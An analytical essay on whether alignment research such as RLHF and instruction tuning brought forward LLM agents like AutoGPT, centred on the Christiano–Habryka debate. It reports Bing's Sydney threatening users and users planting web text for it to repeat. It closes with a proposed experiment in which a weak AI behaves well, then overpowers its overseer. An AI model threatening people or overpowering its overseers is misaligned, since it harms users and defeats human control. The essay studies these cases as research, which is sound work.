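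BigScience, an open collaboration organised by the AI company Hugging Face, released T0 in October 2021. Its members wrote prompts for many public datasets and trained an 11-billion-parameter model on them. They wanted to know whether explicitly training a model on many tasks could enable it to do new ones, a question about generalisation that does not depend on concern about misaligned AI.

Ouyang and colleagues compared these datasets with their own by fine-tuning GPT-3 on each. Contractors compared the answers with those of OpenAI's supervised model:

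| Training data for GPT-3 | Preferred to the supervised model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, including RLHF | 73.4% |
| FLAN | 29.8% |
| T0 | 26.8% |

Public datasets contain many questions with short, checkable answers, whereas most prompts from OpenAI's customers were requests for generated text or brainstorming. The test favoured OpenAI because the prompts came from its service and its own contractors judged the answers. Google and BigScience had independently developed instruction tuning, but had not yet gathered data that suited paying users as well as OpenAI's did.

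### Tools for chatbots and software

Language models used search engines before WebGPT. In July 2021, researchers at Facebook published *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, which gave a chatbot access to a real search engine. One model read the conversation and wrote a query, and the search engine returned documents for use in the reply. The researchers wanted the chatbot to discuss a wider range of topics than Wikipedia covers. The system was less of an agent than WebGPT, because it could not follow links or decide step by step what to do next.

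The idea of training a model to operate a browser is even older. Nakano and colleagues cite projects from 2017 and 2018 that used imitation and reinforcement learning to automate other web tasks, as well as a 2021 system trained to make a series of searches.

In January 2022 Google described LaMDA, a chatbot built on the same base model as FLAN and fine-tuned to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. LaMDA's developers wanted its replies to be safe, supported by sources and interesting. Safety and product quality can be hard to separate as motives, because a chatbot that makes things up is both a safety problem and a poor product.

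Hu and colleagues add MRKL to the early history of tool use. MRKL is a 2022 design in which a language model passes parts of a problem to specialised programs. It came from AI21 Labs, which sold access to its own language models. AI21 and its competitor Cohere were both offering instruction-tuned models by early 2023.

The start-up Adept worked directly on agents and wanted to sell software that did office work. In September 2022 it presented ACT-1, a model trained to operate a web browser in response to typed requests, such as finding a house within a budget. Adept published demonstrations rather than measured results, so ACT-1 is better evidence of what the company wanted to build than of how well the model worked.

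### Function calling

Tool-use tuning became a standard product feature in June 2023, when OpenAI introduced function calling. A developer describes each available function to the model, including its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when a request called for a function and to reply with its name and arguments in JSON. For the flight to Oslo, the model would return something like:

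```
{"name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": "{\"to\": \"Oslo\", \"date\": \"12 May\"}"}
```

OpenAI presented function calling as a more reliable way to get structured data from a model and to connect the model to other software. AutoGPT's developers had needed this and had written code to repair invalid JSON. Function calling reduced the problem, but the model could still produce invalid JSON or invent a function argument.

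OpenAI's competitors took about half a year to offer a similar feature. Anthropic added a trial version of tool use to Claude in November 2023, and Google offered developers function calling in its Gemini models in December. Academic groups worked on the same problem at the same time. Hu and colleagues mention Gorilla, which combined fine-tuning with looking up a tool's current documentation, and ToolLLM, which extended training to thousands of real services. Toolformer had taught a base model to call tools in February 2023, and Gorilla appeared a few weeks before OpenAI's feature.

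### Copying instruction tuning cheaply

By then, instruction tuning no longer required a large team of contractors. Self-Instruct, from December 2022, started with 175 tasks written by people. Its researchers had the base version of GPT-3 write new instructions and answers, filtered out poor or repetitive ones, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining set of roughly 52,000 instructions. The fine-tuned model roughly matched an early InstructGPT model on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks.

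In March 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca with a similar procedure. They used text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples for less than \$500, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than \$100. In a small blind comparison, people judged Alpaca's answers about as good as text-davinci-003's.

Alpaca inherited the results of OpenAI's RLHF through text-davinci-003, so its low cost shows how cheaply others could copy instruction tuning once someone had done it. Self-Instruct generated its data with a base model, so it could in principle have come before InstructGPT, but its researchers already knew from InstructGPT and from datasets such as Natural Instructions that the training was worth attempting.

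### Independent origins

The dates show how far other groups were from the alignment teams on each kind of training:

| Training | Alignment teams | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences as a reward for text | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Böhm and colleagues, 2019; earlier work on translation and dialogue |
| Supervised tuning on instructions | First InstructGPT models, January 2021 | Natural Instructions, April 2021; Wei and colleagues, September 2021; T0, October 2021 |
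| Search engine use | Nakano and colleagues, December 2021 | *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, July 2021; LaMDA, January 2022 |
| General assistants with RLHF | InstructGPT, January to March 2022; Anthropic, April 2022; Sparrow, September 2022 | Later |

Premise 4 is strongest for the last row. Others had used human preferences to train models for single tasks, but alignment teams used the technique to make general assistants. Several groups developed supervised instruction tuning within nine months of each other. OpenAI's alignment researchers were slightly ahead and had better data, but Google and the academic groups developed the method without an alignment motive. Tool-use tuning owes less to alignment research, though WebGPT was more like a modern agent than the search-using chatbots of its time were.

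Whether the premise holds also depends on the agent. ReAct's main experiments used PaLM, so they did not rely on this tuning. AutoGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with methods its alignment researchers developed. Much of the credit in AutoGPT's case therefore belongs to alignment research, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pay for it.

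## Whether companies would have built the same tuning anyway

Premise 5 is that no one would soon have built equivalent tuning for product reasons. A public dispute from early 2023 bears directly on it, although neither side said much about agents. Christiano (2023) defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, challenged him in the comments. They started far apart, but by the end Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought that ChatGPT had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks.

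### Christiano's case

Christiano accepted that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, but thought it had made little difference to companies' revenue by January 2023, because imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought this also made it more certain that someone would use it. He also argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress is probably small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

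Growing demand would have led companies to adopt RLHF eventually, but not necessarily as early. Christiano wrote that his team worked on it before it was commercially important, and that it would otherwise have come later, "when it mattered".

His account also suggests that companies would have built the same tuning somewhat later. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. A first attempt with a language model in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to finish a full version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first project in 2019, after building much of the necessary infrastructure. A company that started only once it had a commercial reason would have had to repeat some of this work, though with better models and tools.

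Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either had no effect, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejected both conclusions. He replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and he thought most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. If his work did speed up capabilities, one would have to weigh that harm against the benefits. On this view, his work could have mattered even if RLHF was inevitable, so premise 5 needs an estimate of the delay.

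### Habryka's case

Habryka thought Christiano's view was hard to reconcile with the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. He believed RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

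He also denied that others would have done the same work at about the same time. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused company setting up RLHF. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The interval was actually nearly two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his point.

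DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, published two months before ChatGPT, is the obvious counterexample, but a doubtful one. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists it beside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as a prominent use of RLHF. But Habryka had asked for teams that did not descend from Christiano's circle, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Sparrow, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind.

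Other companies adopted RLHF quickly after ChatGPT. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* names GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as models tuned with it. Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. This shows how fast a well-funded company could copy a published method that had just produced a successful product. It is weaker evidence about when Meta or Google would have developed the method if OpenAI had neither published it nor released ChatGPT.

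Developers of open models faced a longer delay. In 2023, Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn* gave a rough guess that they were starting about a year and a half behind in technology. The guess compares Meta's OPT with GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA with DeepMind's Chinchilla. These are all base models, so much of the lag was unrelated to RLHF.

The dispute was also about the motives of John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because GPT-3 did so well, and wanted to make useful things. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercialising AI.

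John Schulman had led the development of PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so he had both the interest and the tools to develop RLHF. In August 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment. This confirms that he cared about alignment, but it does not show that he would have given up RLHF in 2021. Many people who worry about AI risk, including Paul Christiano, considered RLHF worth doing because of that worry.

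### ChatGPT without RLHF

Habryka's claim about the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is too strong. ChatGPT used a GPT-3.5 model, with newer pre-training than the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had been selling instruction-tuned models since January 2022. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to three other factors: OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users instead of serving developers, anyone could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought a model trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

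Habryka called this question the likely crux. He thought good supervised data would be much harder to produce and would give developers less control over things like controversial statements, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that the main problem with those chatbots was their much weaker underlying models.

Christiano cited as evidence the modest difference between text-davinci-002, a supervised model, and text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. Scale's small test only partly supports him, because the RLHF model did much better than the supervised one when the prompt contained no worked examples. Most people who tried ChatGPT typed a request without examples, so the difference may have been larger for them than for the developers who had used these models until then and could write examples.

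Two other participants disagreed about how ChatGPT compared with earlier models. Ajeya Cotra thought the free and convenient chat interface explained most of the excitement. She thought a model built from imitation and clever prompts would have impressed a journalist or investor about as much. Matthew Barnett had tried to hold dialogues with text-davinci-002 and got poor results, but within hours of ChatGPT's release, it seemed qualitatively better to him. He acknowledged that he might have prompted the older model badly.

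Average quality may also be the wrong measure. Another commenter argued that scores on ordinary test questions are poor evidence of how a chatbot will behave when hostile users try to make it misbehave, which is what a large company fears. Someone else guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, the close scores of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 understate RLHF's value to a business.

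### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In some conversations it called itself Sydney, and it argued with users or threatened them. Habryka saw the chatbot as a test of the dispute. Gwern Branwen, a widely read writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney by supervised learning without RLHF. If so, Habryka wrote, the choice between the two methods determined whether the product was economically viable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot.

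One commenter accepted the guess but blamed the quality of Microsoft's training, noting that Sydney often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft used only more supervised training.

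Sydney and ChatGPT are harder to compare because they differed in their base models as well as in whatever tuning they had received. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, but did not explain in the announcement how it had tuned the model. Sydney also read search results, and some users put text on the web in the hope that Sydney would find and repeat it. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, which needed no new training.

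Sydney shows that a chatbot with a strong base model can embarrass its maker. But it is only weak evidence that supervised tuning could not have produced a product like ChatGPT. The claim about Sydney's training began as an outsider's guess, and a model given careful supervised tuning might have behaved much better.

### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Christiano at first thought the figure of $10 billion unreasonable. If one credited every important event on that scale, he argued, including Google's decisions, the invention of the transformer and the founding of OpenAI, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. He asked how much investment there was to explain, and Habryka worked it out roughly as follows:

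| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years, at 50% | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Part that depends on which products succeed, at half | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| $10 billion as a share of that part | 20% | 8% |

Habryka found a share of 8% to 20% reasonable for the most successful AI product of recent years.

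A later reply corrected the reasoning about sums, and the correction helped his case. When independent causes combine, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there could be 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion, since $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$. Adding up the effects themselves would allow only ten.

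The size of the total surprised Christiano, who had not realised that Habryka defined AI investment so broadly. Ten billion dollars was only 2% to 5% of that total, and he was willing to accept an effect of that size. He guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

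Habryka made two adjustments to reach his own estimate of eight to sixteen weeks. He thought this money would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so count for three to five times as much. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

A simple model, which neither of them used, shows what drives the difference. Let $f$ be the increase in investment as a fraction of the total, $D$ the time it lasts, and $m$ the multiplier for money aimed at AGI. Let $e$ allow for diminishing returns, so that 1% more investment speeds up progress by $e$ per cent. The time gained is then roughly

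$$\Delta t \approx e\, m\, f\, D.$$

With $e = \tfrac13$, an increase of 2% to 5% for one year gives less than a week, as Christiano guessed. The other rows keep that value:

| Assumption | Weeks gained |
|---|---|
| One year, ordinary investment | 0.3–0.9 |
| One year, investment worth three to five times as much | 1.0–4.3 |
| Three years, investment worth three to five times as much | 3.1–13 |

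To reach eight to sixteen weeks, the extra investment has to persist, or the race between companies has to add to its effect. The estimate of total investment also matters, because the same sum is more important when the total is smaller. One commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high, since four big companies spending $50 billion each would imply hiring about 55,000 people apiece, when each has 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The commenter guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Habryka's figure of $100 billion for start-ups and new organisations gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion would be nearly 7%.

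In early February, after a report that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing consumer product in history, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. If that increase applies to the whole effect on timelines, his range becomes 12 to 24 weeks.

These figures are all for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, so his original range implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. If Christiano is right that supervised training would have worked almost as well, RLHF's share is close to zero. Christiano also expected the public to notice how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, though it was also trained with RLHF.

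Long after writing the post, Christiano added a guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent from 2017 to 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He called the guesses wild, and they cover only his own work, not that of everyone who worked on RLHF for alignment reasons.

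The estimates agree on the order of magnitude because both men treated ChatGPT as a small addition to a large flow of money. Neither had a way to measure how investment turns into progress, so the narrow range reflects their shared assumptions more than actual knowledge.

### AutoGPT with supervised tuning alone

One comparison in the comments applies to agents. A developer who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year reported a big improvement from the base model davinci to text-davinci-002, but a less clear gain from text-davinci-003. Another user agreed, saying that the base model needed careful coaxing and soon started to repeat itself, but "you can just tell 002 what to do", and it would usually at least try. Text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model, so tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

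AutoGPT relied on this ability to start a task from its description, and supervised tuning seems able to supply it. Text-davinci-002 ran ReAct and beat every open model in AgentBench, and Vicuna handled AutoGPT's prompt better than the untuned LLaMA. But Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's conversations, so it inherited some effects of RLHF. LIMA was not trained on them, and its replies still compared well with text-davinci-003's, but nobody reported trying it in AutoGPT. These results make it likely that a version of GPT-4 with only supervised tuning could have kept AutoGPT's loop running in the spring of 2023.

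RLHF may still have made agents more reliable. If its main benefit is to prevent bad replies, that benefit grows with the length of the run. If it reduced the share of bad replies from 4% to 2%, a person chatting with the model would see one fewer in every fifty replies. A 50-step agent that fails after any bad reply would finish $0.98^{50}\approx 36\%$ of its runs instead of $0.96^{50}\approx 13\%$. A scaffold could achieve part of this improvement without RLHF by sampling several replies and choosing the best, as one commenter did by hand with five answers at a time, but it would need a reliable way to choose.

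Companies also wanted chatbots, and an agent can use much of what a chatbot learns. A chatbot has to understand a request in ordinary words, stop when its turn ends and keep track of a conversation. An agent also needs skills that a chatbot doesn't, such as writing valid JSON and noticing that a file never reached the server. Some chat products would have helped less. One participant thought Character.AI, a popular service for talking to fictional characters, worked mostly through prompts and training on role-play, although nobody in the discussion knew whether it used RLHF. A model trained to stay in character would be a poor basis for AutoGPT. OpenAI's paying customers wanted summaries, drafts and answers on request, and serving them leads fairly directly to a model that an agent can use.

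The dates support the view that companies would have built the same tuning anyway. Other groups had published supervised instruction tuning about a year and a half before AutoGPT, and some of OpenAI's competitors were selling tuned models by early 2023. But those models were weaker than GPT-4, and AutoGPT appeared only 16 days after GPT-4's release. For AutoGPT to appear when it did without alignment research, someone at OpenAI would have had to apply the published methods to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

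Building the same tuning would not have taken OpenAI long once it decided to do so. InstructGPT's supervised stage had needed few prompts and very little computation. Collecting better data than FLAN's or T0's would have taken the most time, but OpenAI's customers were already supplying suitable requests. A delay of months seems more plausible than one of years, though this is a judgement about a company under commercial pressure and no experiment can check it.

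Habryka's argument is stronger about attention. By March 2023, ChatGPT had shown millions of people, many of them programmers, that a language model would do what they asked. Nakajima also got the idea for BabyAGI from it. If ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF, then without RLHF AutoGPT might have been just as feasible, but far fewer people might have been ready to build or use it.

The effect of RLHF research on useful agents is harder to trace. AutoGPT did little practical work, and later agents improved through better pre-training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, both of which companies had an obvious commercial reason to fund. RLHF research could have sped up those improvements by attracting money to the field, an effect Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate, or by giving companies the people and software for reinforcement learning on language models. Their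 exchange does not separate the two effects.

Christiano thought that critics had focused on the wrong issue. In his view, the main argument that safety-minded researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all. If he is right, asking only about the tuning leaves out the larger part of their influence on agents, because better pre-training also improved agents.

### The overhang argument

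Even if RLHF did bring agents forward, Christiano thought that faster progress later would cancel most of the safety benefit of slowing down by avoiding it. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate what AI systems could do, leaving unused potential that he called an overhang. Progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Slower spending has a similar effect, since a field that has spent little can expand very fast later. He would rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because that leaves less room for a sudden increase.

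In METR's later tests of GPT-4, the base model had a 5% success rate. Someone who saw only that result would have badly underestimated what GPT-4 could do, and anyone who worked out how to tune it could have unlocked the extra ability cheaply and almost at once.

An overhang takes time to build up, however. If companies would have tuned their models within months anyway, little hidden potential would have accumulated, and avoiding RLHF would have done little harm of this kind. If they would have taken years, the overhang would have been larger, but alignment researchers would also have given up a longer delay by developing RLHF. Christiano's argument that others would soon have adopted RLHF therefore weakens his argument from overhang, though either argument, if correct, would reduce the net harm of his work.

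One critic thought it would be better if people noticed the overhang and agreed not to rush. The critic also doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment easier, since reckless developers can use it too. Christiano expected AI that does research to speed up risk and alignment about equally. He thought having nearly dangerous systems to study mattered more, because most effective safety work would happen only once such systems existed.

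By that standard, an extra few months with AutoGPT were worth little, because AutoGPT was far from dangerous. The instruction-tuned models behind it were more useful to safety researchers. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude as agents in 2023 and learned how to build scaffolds and how much a prompt can change a result. Researchers could have learned some of this from base models with worked examples, but more slowly.

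Early agents also make certain experiments possible. Christiano wanted to see whether a weak AI, trained under a weak overseer, would behave well for a long time and then overpower the overseer once it could. He thought such a result would convince most machine learning researchers that a stronger system might do the same to a stronger overseer. A sceptic replied that these experiments can also advance capabilities. Researchers might first have to reward the agent for exploring its surroundings to produce the betrayal, and if that worked, they would also have shown other developers a way to build a more capable agent.
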